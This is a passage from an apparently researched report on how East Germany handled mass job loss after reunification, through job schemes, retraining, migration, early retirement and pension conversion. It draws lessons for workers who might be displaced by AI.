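Job creation schemes paid unemployed people a wage for temporary work in the public interest, such as environmental clean-up, youth work or tourism projects. Ketzmerick puts the average number of participants in 1992 at 400,000. By 1995 the schemes accounted for a fifth of the agency's eastern budget, more than training did.

The rules required the work to be additional, meaning that no ordinary firm would have done it. This protected private businesses from subsidised competition. It also meant that participants learned little that a private employer would pay for and had less time to look for other work.

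Caliendo, Hujer and Thomsen found in *The employment effects of job-creation schemes in Germany* (2008) that the schemes had negative or negligible effects on most groups' later employment, though long-term unemployed people had begun to benefit by the end of the period studied. They also compared sectors in *Sectoral heterogeneity in the employment effects of job creation schemes in Germany* (2005), and again found that the schemes generally did not help people back into regular work. Both studies cover schemes that ran around 2000. The results might have been different in 1992, when more of the participants had only just lost a job.

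The schemes did little to help most people back into regular work. Ketzmerick defends them on the grounds that many participants had no chance of an ordinary job, because there was so little demand for labour, and that the schemes kept them in contact with other people. Lechner and Wunsch also mention the value of a daily routine and of earning a wage instead of drawing benefits, but they did not measure either. The case for the schemes as social policy is therefore plausible but unproven.

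### Retraining workers whose jobs AI could do

The closest American evidence on AI comes from programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which funds most federal training for jobseekers. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched about 108,000 people who trained between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. Many of the trainees most exposed to AI had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

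Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers soon after the course, a gain of about 14 percent. Those from less exposed occupations gained more. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29 percent less than the average for highly exposed trainees. In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute it mainly to moves into less exposed work and, to a smaller degree, to courses that taught skills useful alongside AI.

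These results are encouraging, but they offer little evidence about mass displacement. The economists followed earnings for only three quarters after the course. The first version kept only people who had earnings throughout, though including the others hardly changed the result. Most of the training took place before generative AI was in wide use, so the workers had occupations highly exposed to AI, but most had not lost their jobs to it.

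The largest gains also came when employers were desperate for staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a course is a stronger signal to employers when they have to consider people they would normally turn down. The East German evidence is consistent with this, because short training worked in districts with comparatively low unemployment and seemed to do nothing elsewhere, although the groups were small. However, Hyman and colleagues also cite a review of more than 200 evaluations that found some evidence that labour market programmes work better when unemployment is high. Both findings could be right, because a course taken in an ordinary recession fills the time until hiring recovers, whereas in East Germany hiring did not recover for years. Hiring might also take years to recover after a large AI shock.

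*Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) describes a trial that randomly offered some American jobseekers training as well as help with job hunting. Those offered training took about two years to catch up with the others' earnings. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that earlier randomised trials found no statistically significant gains in jobs or pay. Matching studies, including those of eastern Germany, may therefore make training look more effective than it is.

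Jacobs and Canedy's own study covers 23 million periods of participation in the same American programme. They scored each one from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to the change in pay and to whether the person had moved to less routine work, which was the hardest to automate with earlier computers. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. About 45 percent of people went back to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. The study had no comparison group. Only about 5 percent of people had received any training, so the results mostly reflect help with job hunting. Those who trained did somewhat better, and apprenticeships did best, but they made up just 2 percent of the training.

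Employers might do more of the retraining themselves if AI made them richer, and German evidence on robots and trade gives this idea some support. *Training or Retiring?* (Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues, 2025) compared 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Training was lower where import competition had grown and higher where industry had installed more robots. But the extra training was in services, while more of the older factory workers retired early. This evidence is indirect, because the paper estimated each area's training from its mix of industries. If AI followed the robot pattern, there would be money for training, but much of it would go to people who had not lost their jobs.

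### How long a trade has to last

In the calculation above, a woman who retrained in 1993 needed 22 months for the course and about 30 more to make up for the work she had missed, so she was better off only if her new occupation stayed in demand for more than four years. Someone who started a 22-month course when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would have finished in September 2024 and would break even around March 2027. By June 2026, American firms already employed fewer young people in the most exposed occupations than they had in November 2022. A retrained 45-year-old is also a beginner, but payroll data are grouped by age, so they can't be used to tell whether employers treat older beginners the same way.

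Short courses need a much shorter forecast, about a year in total, but those in eastern Germany mostly updated people's skills in the occupation they already had. Such courses would suit a bookkeeper whose firm still needs bookkeepers who can use AI, but would do little for one whose whole occupation was disappearing and who would need something closer to retraining.

Caseworkers in 1993 also had better information than caseworkers would have in an AI shock, because West Germany was already an example of the economy they were moving people towards. By 1995 construction's share of jobs was more than twice as high in the eastern states as in the West, so anyone who compared the two could have guessed that the construction boom would end. Officials have no similar example of what employment looks like after much more capable AI.

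Forecasts about AI's effect on particular occupations have already gone wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. Ten years later, the American College of Radiology called staff shortages the profession's biggest challenge, according to *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists interpret unclear results, plan treatment and take legal responsibility. A training office that followed Hinton's advice would have steered people away from a job with plenty of vacancies.

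Measures of AI exposure don't solve the problem of choosing retraining courses, because they disagree about which jobs are at risk. Most of them look at what AI can do now, but *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) assesses which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score for each attempt. Power plant operators, railway conductors and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling look safe on the usual measures, but the paper rates their work as highly learnable. Physicians and musicians look exposed on the usual measures, but the paper rates the learnability of their work as low. An official would give opposite advice about these jobs depending on the measure.

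Caseworkers can avoid forecasting demand for workers by sending people wherever employers are short of staff now, as they did in East Germany. American training programmes do something similar. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants go into low-paid support jobs in high demand, such as nursing assistant. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald lists "learn a trade" among the technology industry's standard answers to people who lose their jobs to AI. Manual trades may well stay in demand for longer than office work, since current AI does less of the work they involve. But in the United States, part of today's demand for building workers comes from temporary work on data centres.

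## Who left, and what happened to the places they left

Many East Germans moved to West Germany, or commuted from the East to a western job, instead of waiting for a training course or a public job.

### Two waves

The first wave of migration began before reunification had put anyone out of work. About 33,000 people moved from East to West in 1988 and 388,000 in 1989, after Hungary opened its border with Austria and the Wall fell (Riphahn and Sauer, 2024, *Earnings Assimilation of Post-reunification East German Migrants in West Germany*). Many people feared that the East German government would close the border again. In surveys that Burda and Hunt cite, politics was the main reason for leaving until the election of March 1990, and joining family came second. Economic reasons became the main ones once it was clear that the two countries would unite. The million people who had left by the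 end of 1991, about 6 percent of the population, therefore include many who did not leave because of the labour market collapse.

*The turnaround in internal migration between East and West Germany* (Stawarz, Sander and colleagues, 2020) uses official change-of-address records to track moves between the two regions from 1991 to 2018, excluding Berlin. About 230,000 people moved west in 1991. The number fell for some years, rose again to more than 190,000 in 2001, and by 2018 was less than half the 2001 figure. Between 80,000 and 90,000 people moved east each year throughout the period, so the balance depended almost entirely on how many easterners left.

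The East lost a net 1.2 million people to the West in those 28 years. Burda and Hunt also find a net loss of 1.2 million, but for 1989 to 1999, and they count East Berlin as eastern and West Berlin as western. The 28-year figure leaves out 1989 and 1990, when almost 800,000 people left and hardly anyone came. Adding those two years brings the total close to 2 million, or about one East German in eight.

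In 2017, for the first time, more people moved east than west, giving the East a net gain of 4,000. Among German citizens this had already happened in 2014. The recent gains are uneven. According to official figures cited in Logan's *Why are fewer people moving to Germany?*, Brandenburg gained 9,000 people from other German states in 2025, while Thuringia lost 6,000. Some of Brandenburg's gain is probably Berliners moving to the suburbs, since the state surrounds Berlin, which lost 12,000 people that year.

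### Who went

Young adults left at several times the rate of everyone else. The table shows the share of each age group in the East that moved west in a single year, based on figures from Stawarz and colleagues.

| Moved west during the year | Aged 18–24 | Aged 25–29 | Aged 30–49 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 2001 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
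| 2018 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

At the 2001 rate, 29 percent of 18-year-olds in the East would have moved west before turning 25, although some would have come back. Between 1991 and 2020 the East lost a net 700,000 people aged 18 to 29, only 80,000 of them after 2009, according to the review *30 Years of East-West Migration in Germany* (Rosenbaum-Feldbrügge, Stawarz and Sander, 2022). Among people over 50, arrivals and departures had roughly balanced since the mid-1990s.

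Address records show that about as many women as men moved from East to West until the mid-2000s, and that more men did after that, although women are commonly believed to have left in larger numbers. The East's net loss of women was still larger, mainly because more men than women moved from West to East, especially in the 1990s. Women also left at a younger age, often between 18 and 24, and young women were more likely than young men to move from the countryside to a city, as they are in western Germany. In parts of the rural East, there are fewer than 70 women for every 100 men among people aged 18 to 29.

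Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2009) confirm in *Who stays, who goes, who returns?* that men and women moved in proportionate numbers, but find that among people who had lived in the East in 1989, women were more likely to leave. Men may have returned more often, which would hide the difference in the address records. The survey may also have lost track of more of the men who moved. Either way, eastern villages do have a shortage of young women, but the idea that women fled west while men stayed behind is mostly wrong.

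Whether emigrants appear more skilled than the people who stayed depends on whom the data cover. Hunt (2006), in *Staunching Emigration from East Germany*, found that young emigrants were much more skilled than stayers, older emigrants were slightly more skilled, and commuters were no more skilled. Social security records show no such pattern in the 1990s, but they leave out students and new graduates, who were the typical skilled emigrants. Western civil servants, bankers and insurance staff also moved east between 1992 and 1997, and one estimate puts the net loss of skills in those years at zero. The serious loss came with the second wave, when young people left for western universities and apprenticeships.

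People who had lost a job were also more likely to move or commute to the West. In Burda and Hunt's survey data, 15 percent of emigrants and 30 percent of commuters had recently been laid off, compared with 6 percent of those who stayed. Of the easterners who began living or working in the West between 1990 and 1999, 62 percent commuted and kept their eastern home. Commuters usually stopped after a while, so they account for only about a third of the time easterners spent in the West.

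Estimates of the share of emigrants who came back range from 16 to 32 percent, although about 60 percent of easterners in the West told interviewers in the 2000s that they wanted to return. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that older and single people were more likely to go home. Life satisfaction rose after the move among people who stayed in the West, but not among those who later returned.

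### Why higher wages kept the young at home

Eastern unemployment rose sharply in the early 1990s, yet fewer and fewer people left. Burda and Hunt explain this with wages. For each year from 1991 to 1999, they counted the people who moved from one German state to another and related the number to conditions in both states, using moves within the West as a benchmark. In simplified form, the equation is

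log(movers) = a + b₁ × log(wage at home) + b₂ × log(wage at destination) + b₃ × log(unemployed at home) + b₄ × log(unemployed at destination)

Because the variables are in logarithms, each b is roughly the percentage change in movers when wages or unemployment rise by 1 percent. The table converts the estimates into the effect of a 10 percent rise at home.

| Effect on the number leaving | Aged 18–24 | Aged 25–49 | Aged 50–64 |
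|---|---|---|---|
| Wages at home rise by 10% | −23% | −14% | −6% |
| Unemployed at home rise by 10% | about 0 | +1% | +3% |

In 1992 migration from East to West was falling by about 14 percent a year. Wages account for all of that decline among the young and about two-thirds of it among people aged 25 to 49. The effects on migration of wages in the oldest group and of unemployment in the youngest are too small to distinguish from zero.

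The young cared less about unemployment because most of them had no job to lose. They typically went west to study or to start a first job. A 19-year-old in Leipzig in 1992 had to decide where a career would pay, and eastern wages were rising so fast that she could reasonably expect them to reach the western level by the time she finished studying. A 45-year-old who had just lost his job there needed work immediately. Emigrants who had been laid off were on average five years older than other emigrants. But there were many more young emigrants, so their behaviour determined total emigration.

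Young people also have longer to recover the cost of moving. If moving west brings an extra €3,000 a year and costs €30,000, including the sale of a house and some value for the loss of nearby friends, it pays off after ten years, which makes it worthwhile at 20 but not at 58.

This may also explain why Akerlof and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 1991. Few of the workers they surveyed said they would move for higher pay, and the economists expected unemployment to drive migration. Workers are older than students and school leavers, so a survey of workers would miss most of the people for whom pay mattered most.

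Burda and Hunt did not correct for reverse causation. If many people leave a region, for example, employers there may have to raise pay to keep the rest. They argue that such effects would make wages look less important than they are, and that the unions had fixed the path of eastern wages in 1990 and 1991 anyway. An earlier paper by Hunt, with data to 1996, also found that the narrowing wage gap was the most important reason emigration fell.

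The unions had wanted high eastern wages partly to stop people moving west, and they succeeded in this. The same wages probably put many older workers out of work. The policy also relied on a promise that eastern pay would soon match western pay, but eastern pay stopped catching up from about 1995. Burda and Hunt suggest that young people who had been waiting then gave up on the East, causing the second wave of emigration. This fits the timing, but they could not test it directly. Wages and unemployment together explain at most half of the rise in emigration in 1998.

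### What the move did for people's pay

Between 1990 and 1999, emigrants' pay rose by about 83 percent in the year they moved, and commuters' pay roughly doubled. People who stayed gained 14 percent in an average year. The emigrant figure is uncertain because it falls to 51 percent without the survey's adjustments for who took part. Emigrants who moved back lost almost a third of their pay.

Riphahn and Sauer used social security records up to 2017 to follow 4,069 East Germans who started work in the West between 1992 and 1999. In their first full-time job there, these migrants earned about 18 percent less than West Germans of the same age, sex and education. The gap closed by about 0.6 percentage points a year, so an average migrant would have needed about 30 years to catch up.

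Easterners whose first job was in the public sector had almost no gap, and the gap for women was about 17 points smaller than for men. Part of the overall gap arose because West Germans had often been with their employer for years. When the two economists compared the migrants only with West Germans who had also just changed jobs, the starting gap was about 5 points smaller.

The slow catch-up in average pay partly reflects who stayed in full-time work in the West. The migrants who started furthest behind were the first to leave it, which raised the average for those who remained. When Riphahn and Sauer tracked each person's pay over time, only university graduates gained on westerners. Migrants with vocational training stayed about as far behind as they had started.

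Burda and Hunt found no such gap for eastern men by 1999, but their sample was small, and a one-year snapshot of workers in the West over-represents migrants who did well enough to stay there. Riphahn and Sauer's records are much larger and follow the same people over time, so the slower catch-up they found is more believable. Migrants could still be far better off than if they had stayed in the East. Riphahn and Sauer cite a study by Emmler and Fitzenberger that compared migrants with similar people in the East and found large gains in both pay and employment.

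### The places they left

The five eastern states, excluding Berlin, had about 14.5 million people in 1991 and 12.5 million in 2013, according to DW's *'Two million fewer Germans in former East'* (2015). Burda and Hunt, who include East Berlin but not West Berlin, report that the population fell by 8.7 percent between the end of 1988 and the end of 1999.

| Cause of the change, 1989–1999 | Share of 1988 population |
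|---|---|
| People moving west, minus people moving east | −7.2% |
| Births minus deaths | −4.7% |
| Net immigration from abroad | +2.5% |
| Unexplained difference in the records | +0.6% |

Emigration caused more of the loss than the table shows. If a woman moved from Dresden to Munich at 22 and had two children there, she appears as one resident lost to emigration, while the two children she might have had in Dresden appear as missing births. But the birth rate fell sharply among people who stayed too, so the East would have had far fewer children even without migration.

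The population aged quickly. In 1989 East Germans were on average about two and a half years younger than West Germans, and they are now several years older. Destatis, Germany's statistical office, attributes this partly to migration within Germany and partly to the far smaller number of immigrants from abroad who settled in the East. Ageing affected the labour market later. Unemployment was above 18 percent in 2005, but in August 2026 the IW, a research institute close to employers, warned that the eastern states would lose 22 percent of their workers without immigration (ntv, *Ostdeutschland droht ohne Zuwanderung Verlust von 22 Prozent der Arbeitskräfte*, 2026).

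The old industrial cities lost many people in the 1990s, but Leipzig, Dresden and some other cities have attracted skilled workers since the early 2000s. The countryside has continued to lose young people, especially women. Many of the people who returned to the East settled in rural districts along the old border, within commuting distance of western jobs.

Accounts of the rural East often describe closed schools, doctors' surgeries and bus routes. These accounts are plausible, since schools eventually close where there are far fewer children. But migration statistics do not record closures, and they cannot separate those caused by emigration from those the lower birth rate would have caused anyway. It is also harder to prove that emigration left behind a less capable workforce than to prove that the region aged. The claim rests mainly on who left in the second wave, and nobody knows how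 productive the region would be if they had stayed.

The Saarland, a western state with no communist past, also lost much of its population after its old industries declined (van Deuverden 2025, *35 Jahre Deutsche Einheit*). This makes it more likely that a concentrated loss of jobs from AI would also lead people to leave, provided they had somewhere better to go.

### Would AI leave anywhere to go?

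East Germans could move to a large, rich labour market a few hours away that had not suffered the same shock. They were citizens there, spoke the language and held certificates that employers recognised. Few migrants have faced lower barriers. Even so, migration offset only part of the job losses. East Germany lost about 3.4 million jobs, and about a million people, including children and pensioners, left by the end of 1991.

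AI could hit many regions at once, and the places that usually attract newcomers may be among the most exposed. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated that generative AI could affect at least half the tasks of about four in ten workers in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, but only about three in ten in Las Vegas. The difference is not huge, but it means an office worker who lost her job to AI in a small town could not count on finding the same job in a big city. In East Germany, a metalworker from Chemnitz could look for the same work in Stuttgart.

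Some places would be less exposed to AI, but many of them would have lower pay. If people respond to wages as strongly as young East Germans did, few would move to the lower-paid ones. A country where firms adopted AI more slowly might offer better jobs, but most people could not simply move there for work.

People don't always move when they have somewhere to go. The best-known American example is the surge in Chinese imports after 2000, which closed factories in some towns and left others almost untouched. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019. Only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. Most of the others who lost work stayed and did not have a job.

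So in both countries, migration mostly helped younger people. If AI removed that option, people in their twenties would lose much more than 55-year-olds, few of whom leave even when there are good jobs elsewhere.

### Leaving an occupation instead of a region

If every region has the same problem, young people may avoid the occupations AI threatens instead of moving away. This may already be happening in computing. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects rather than skipping university.

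Nobody has shown how much of the fall in computing enrolment AI caused. Press coverage links it to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Computing had been growing unusually fast, so some decline might have happened without AI, and students may be reacting to headlines more than to their own job prospects. Graduate enrolment has fallen even further, by 27 percent in two years, but visa rules and other obstacles for foreign students could explain part of that.

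The closest parallel with East Germany is that the young move first. A 19-year-old can easily pick a different degree, just as a school leaver in Leipzig could pick a university in Munich. A 45-year-old programmer has a mortgage, a salary that depends on experience, and perhaps two years of retraining ahead of him if he wants to leave the field.

The reasons for moving are less alike. Young East Germans responded mainly to pay, but in exposed American occupations, hiring of beginners has fallen while their pay has barely changed. Students choosing a degree may care more about their chance of getting a job than about pay. German school leavers in Leibing's study reacted to unemployment when choosing between university and an apprenticeship. But expectations seem to have mattered in both cases. The second wave of emigration peaked about six years after eastern wages stopped catching up, once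 people no longer believed they would. Computing enrolment likewise began to fall well after ChatGPT appeared, and it could keep falling for years even if hiring stayed the same.

Switching occupation does less harm to places than emigration, because a student who chooses nursing over software can still live near her parents, pay local taxes and send her children to the local school. But switching helps only if there are safer occupations to move into. Giving up computing for accounting, which is also exposed to AI, is something like moving from Saxony to Thuringia, which was also part of East Germany.

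An occupation that young people avoid ages, as the eastern states did. If fewer people start engineering degrees in the 2020s, any firms that still need experienced engineers to check AI output in the 2030s will have fewer to choose from. East German employers went from having far too many applicants to worrying about a shortage within about twenty years. The change could come sooner in an occupation, because an employer can't fill a senior post with someone who never learned the job.

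## Early retirement and pensions after broken careers

East Germans over 55 seldom moved west, and a two-year retraining course rarely made sense for them. The government paid many of them to stop working instead. From October 1990 to the end of 1992, unemployed easterners aged 55 or over could claim a pension transition allowance (Altersübergangsgeld), which replaced their unemployment benefit and did not require them to look for a job.

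Lechner and colleagues report that the allowance had an average of 189,000 recipients in 1991 and 639,000 in 1993. In 1993, the employment agency spent about €7 billion, a quarter of its eastern budget, on early retirement. This was more than it spent on training or on job creation schemes, and about as much as it spent on ordinary unemployment benefit. By 1997, most recipients had moved into the normal pension system and only 58,000 were left.

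Ketzmerick puts the number of people who took early retirement at around 900,000, including those in other schemes. In the second half of 1992, 834,000 people were in early retirement and 1.1 million were registered as unemployed. If the early retirees had stayed on the register, registered unemployment would have been about three-quarters higher. According to Rockwool Foundation Berlin, about 80 percent of eastern men born between 1929 and 1931 were unemployed or retired by 1992. The share among western men of that age was 54 percent, because early retirement was common in the West too.

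Early retirement spared many older people a hopeless job search, but it harmed people who were still at school. Once whole age groups had left the firms, hardly anyone was due to retire for about ten years, so few jobs became vacant. The large cohorts born around 1980, when GDR family policy had pushed up the birth rate, left school from the mid-1990s and found few openings. This shortage of jobs, which Ketzmerick describes, probably contributed to the second wave of emigration, along with disappointment over wages.

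### How Germany calculates a pension

The German state pension depends on what a person earned over a whole working life. The formula is

monthly pension = earnings points × pension value × entry factor × type factor

A person's earnings points for a year are their wage divided by the average wage, so someone on half the average gets half a point. The pension value is the monthly pension paid for each point. It has been €42.52 since 1 July 2026, up 4.24 percent on the year before, according to *Einzelfragen zur Abgeordnetenversorgung und gesetzlichen Rentenversicherung* (2026), a note by the German parliament's research service. The entry factor is 1 for people who retire at the normal age and falls by 0.003 for every month they retire early. The type factor is 1 for old-age pensions and lower for some others, such as widows' pensions.

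While people draw unemployment insurance, usually for about a year, they collect pension points as if they were earning 80 percent of their old wage. Afterwards they may depend on a means-tested benefit, which has added very little to their pensions since a reform in 2005. Geyer and Steiner (2010), in *Public pensions, changing employment patterns, and the impact of pension reforms*, put the resulting entitlement at little more than €2 a month. Since 2011 the state has paid no pension contributions for people on this benefit.

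A person who has worked 45 years at the average wage has 45 pension points and receives €1,913 a month. The table follows an invented fitter who started work in 1970 and lost his job in 1990. For simplicity, it applies today's rules to his whole career.

| Part of the career | Points per year | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years in the GDR at the average wage | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 years on unemployment insurance | 0.8 | 1.6 |
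| 4 years on means-tested benefit | 0 | 0 |
| 19 years in jobs at 60% of the average wage | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| 45 years in total | | 33.0 |

His 33 points bring him €1,403 a month, 27 percent less than 45 points would. He lost 4.4 of the other 12 points during the six years without work and 7.6 during the nineteen years of low pay. Drawing the pension two years early would permanently cut it by another 7.2 percent, to €1,302.

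### Turning GDR careers into points

GDR pensions were low and depended only loosely on past contributions. They did not rise with wages, so the people who had retired longest ago were the poorest. *Alte Menschen in den Neuen Bundesländern*, by Kumpmann, Buscher and Gühne, describes how pensions then increased. The government raised them by 17 percent in December 1989. In July 1990, monetary union converted them into deutsche marks at one to one. The accompanying law set the average pension after 45 insured years at 70 percent of the eastern net wage, which raised pensions by about another 28 percent. Two rises of 15 percent followed in 1991. Together, the four increases almost doubled the average pension within twenty months, though consumer prices also rose.

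On 1 January 1992 the western pension formula took effect in the East. Pension offices compared each year's GDR wage with the GDR average, so a worker on the average wage earned one point a year, however low that wage was. Most easterners, including most women, had worked without a break, so they had many points.

The new formula would have cut some pensions, especially women's, because GDR law had given more weight to minimum amounts. For existing pensioners and anyone who retired by the end of 1996, the state topped up pensions to at least the December 1991 level. These top-ups did not grow with wages, and from 1996 the pension insurance gradually offset them against later increases, so many women's pensions rose more slowly than men's in those years.

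The pension insurance adjusted wages earned in the East after 1990 differently. Suppose the average easterner earned €24,000 a year and the average westerner €30,000. The easterner would have received only 0.8 pension points if measured against the western average. The pension insurance therefore multiplied eastern wages by a factor, in this case 1.25, which gave the average easterner a full point.

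To balance this, each point paid less in the East. Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Aktueller Rentenwert Ost und aktueller Rentenwert (West) 1992*, from a German social policy data site, puts the value of an eastern point at 62.3 percent of a western one in 1992. It reached about 87 percent by 1999, barely moved for the next decade and became equal on 1 July 2023, a year earlier than a 2017 law had planned. The same law phased out the wage uplift by the end of 2024, but people keep the points they had already earned with it.

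The gap between eastern and western wages up to 2024 therefore does little to reduce the pension of someone who retires in the East today. Years without work reduce it, and so does having earned less than other easterners. For work done since January 2025, low eastern pay does reduce the pension, because eastern earnings are no longer adjusted upward when pensions are calculated.

### Who gained and who lost

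Easterners who were already pensioners in 1990, or became pensioners soon afterwards, mostly did well financially. Their pensions rose rapidly along with eastern wages, and the jobs crisis could no longer hurt them. Old-age poverty in the East was very high at the start of the 1990s, measured against incomes in Germany as a whole, but it fell quickly. By 2007, 13.2 percent of easterners aged 65 and over were below the poverty line, almost the same share as in the West and lower than the 19.5 percent for easterners of all ages.

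Kumpmann and his colleagues do not think that older easterners were winners of reunification in general. Average state pensions in the East overtook western ones in 1995, but total incomes in old age never caught up, because western pensioners more often had company pensions, savings and their own homes. Eastern pensioners were better off than younger easterners, but many had not wanted to stop working at 57.

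The next generation fared worse. The table, from Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Aktuelle Höhe (2024) der durchschnittlichen Altersrenten nach den Zugangsjahren 2000*, compares the average first pension of people who retired in 2000, scaled up to 2024 values, with that of people who retired in 2024. Both figures are after health and care contributions.

| Monthly pension at 2024 values | Retired in 2000 | Retired in 2024 | Difference |
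|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern men | €1,617 | €1,271 | −21% |
| Western men | €1,362 | €1,355 | −1% |
| Eastern women | €1,169 | €1,218 | +4% |
| Western women | €648 | €929 | +43% |

East German men who retired in 2000 had typically worked thirty or more years in the GDR and about ten in the new economy. Those who retired in 2024 were around 30 when the Wall fell and spent most of their careers after it. Their average pension is about a fifth lower than that of the 2000 retirees, while the average for western men has hardly changed.

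Eastern women's pensions held up because most of the women kept working through the 1990s and 2000s whenever they could, and the state now credits mothers with extra pension points for each child. They still receive far larger pensions than western women, many of whom spent years at home.

Geyer and Steiner found in survey data that eastern men born between 1941 and 1945 had been unemployed for an average of 0.6 years by their early fifties, compared with 1.8 years for those born between 1951 and 1955. For eastern women, the figures were 0.8 and 2.5 years. Western men in the younger group averaged only 0.9 years. In 2010, Geyer and Steiner projected that eastern pensions would fall dramatically among younger cohorts, and for men this has largely happened.

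Unemployment alone can't explain the fall. A pension that is 21 percent lower corresponds to about ten fewer pension points. 1.8 years of unemployment would remove fewer than two points, even if those years earned no pension credit, so men who retired in 2024 would have needed several times as much unemployment to account for the gap. Most of the gap must come from badly paid jobs, part-time work, years outside the insurance system and deductions for early retirement. Some of these also result from displacement, since people who have been unemployed tend to earn less afterwards.

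The averages also hide how unequal careers were after 1990. Some men kept their jobs or found better ones, while others moved between short contracts, job schemes and unemployment for twenty years. In *Ostdeutsche Männer um 50 müssen mit geringeren Renten rechnen*, Simonson, Kelle and colleagues describe such broken careers as typical of the eastern baby boomers, born between 1956 and 1965. The youngest of them will reach the normal retirement age in the early 2030s.

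### Poverty and lost entitlements

*Wachsende Armut, schrumpfende Sicherheit* (Schabram, Aust and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.5 percent of people aged 65 and over across Germany were in income poverty, compared with 16.1 percent of the whole population. People count as income-poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 percent of the median. The rate was 21.3 percent for older women and 17.3 percent for older men. The German government objects that such rates describe the distribution of income, not individual need.

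Kumpmann and his colleagues forecast that the poverty rate among easterners aged 65 to 70 would rise from 12.8 percent in 2007 to 17.2 percent in 2023, and among westerners from 13.6 to 16.1 percent. They warned that their eastern figure might be too high, because well-paid people who had moved west might return to retire. The national figure for 2025 is consistent with the direction of the forecast, but it comes from a different survey and covers everyone over 65.

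A smaller state pension does more harm in the East than in the West because people there have less other income. The state pension makes up 79 percent of the income of easterners over 65, according to *Altersarmut und Alterssicherung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a government answer to questions from the party Die Linke. About three-quarters of eastern pensioners have no company or private pension.

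*Rentenüberleitung abschließen* (2025), a motion by the parliamentary group of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that is strongest in the eastern states, gives the 2023 poverty line for a single person as €1,314 a month. After health and care contributions at the 2024 rate, the fitter with 33 points would receive about €1,237. He would need about 35 points to reach the line, and more now, because incomes have risen since 2023. If he lived with a partner who had a good pension, he would probably not count as poor.

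Some people lost out in the conversion itself. The GDR had promised special pension rights to railway workers, postal workers, nurses, miners who processed lignite and ballet dancers, but the western formula left out most of these rights. Women who had divorced in the GDR also lost out, because they had no claim to a share of their former husband's pension. The GDR had also given supplementary pensions to scientists, doctors and directors of state firms, and had run separate schemes for soldiers, police officers and employees of the Ministry for State Security. The government merged all of these into the general system and capped or cut the pensions of people it considered especially close to the regime. Critics called the caps "pension criminal law".

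Three decades later, the federal government set up a hardship fund for people who had lost entitlements and had pensions close to the level of basic welfare. It made a one-off payment of €2,500, which some states doubled. *Härtefallfond für Betroffene von Härten infolge der Ost-West-Rentenüberleitung*, a leaflet from the Saxon town of Sebnitz, explains that divorced women had to have been married for at least ten years and have raised at least one child during the marriage.

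The government had expected 50,000 to 70,000 former GDR citizens to qualify for the fund. Only 23,924 applied, and by June 2025 the fund had approved 2,734 applications and rejected 18,058. The AfD has an interest in calling this a failure, since it wants a larger fund that pays at least €400 for each year of service, but the counts come from the fund's own office. The main obstacle was that applicants' pensions could not exceed about €830 a month. Long GDR careers usually produced larger pensions, so many applicants had probably lost a promised entitlement without being poor enough to qualify.

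### What AI would do to pension finances

Displacement by AI would reduce pensions decades later in any country that ties them to earnings. East Germans who were 30 in 1990 are only now retiring, and a 30-year-old who lost a career to AI in 2028 would retire in the 2060s. Since the loss builds up unnoticed, governments could easily underestimate it. Pension rules determine how large it is. American Social Security, for example, counts only a person's 35 best-paid years. Under that rule, the fitter's six years without work and four of his low-paid years would not count, so his average earnings would be 17 percent lower instead of 27 percent. A flat-rate pension for all residents would not fall.

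The other problem would be immediate, because Germany pays today's pensions mainly out of today's contributions, which are a percentage of wages. At the end of 2024 it had 34.5 million compulsorily insured people and 19.8 million pensioners, or 1.74 contributors per pensioner. If two million young workers lost their jobs and stopped contributing, the ratio would fall to 1.64. If the state sent two million older workers into retirement, as it did on a smaller scale in East Germany, the ratio would fall to 1.49, because each of them would stop paying in and start drawing a pension.

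Early retirement might still be kinder than years of unemployment for people in their sixties. But each early retiree would cost a pension system far more than a young worker's lost contributions, at least at first. Early retirement would also do little for the young if firms automated the jobs the retirees left.

Germany's pension formula shares such costs between workers and pensioners. When the number of pensioners per contributor rises, the pension value grows more slowly than wages, by about a quarter of the percentage increase. A fall from 1.74 to 1.49 contributors per pensioner raises the number of pensioners per contributor by 17 percent, so the formula would leave pensions about 4 percent lower than they would otherwise be. The rest would have to come from higher contributions or taxes. A guarantee on the pension level limits this adjustment until 2031, so for now taxpayers and workers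 would bear even more of the cost.

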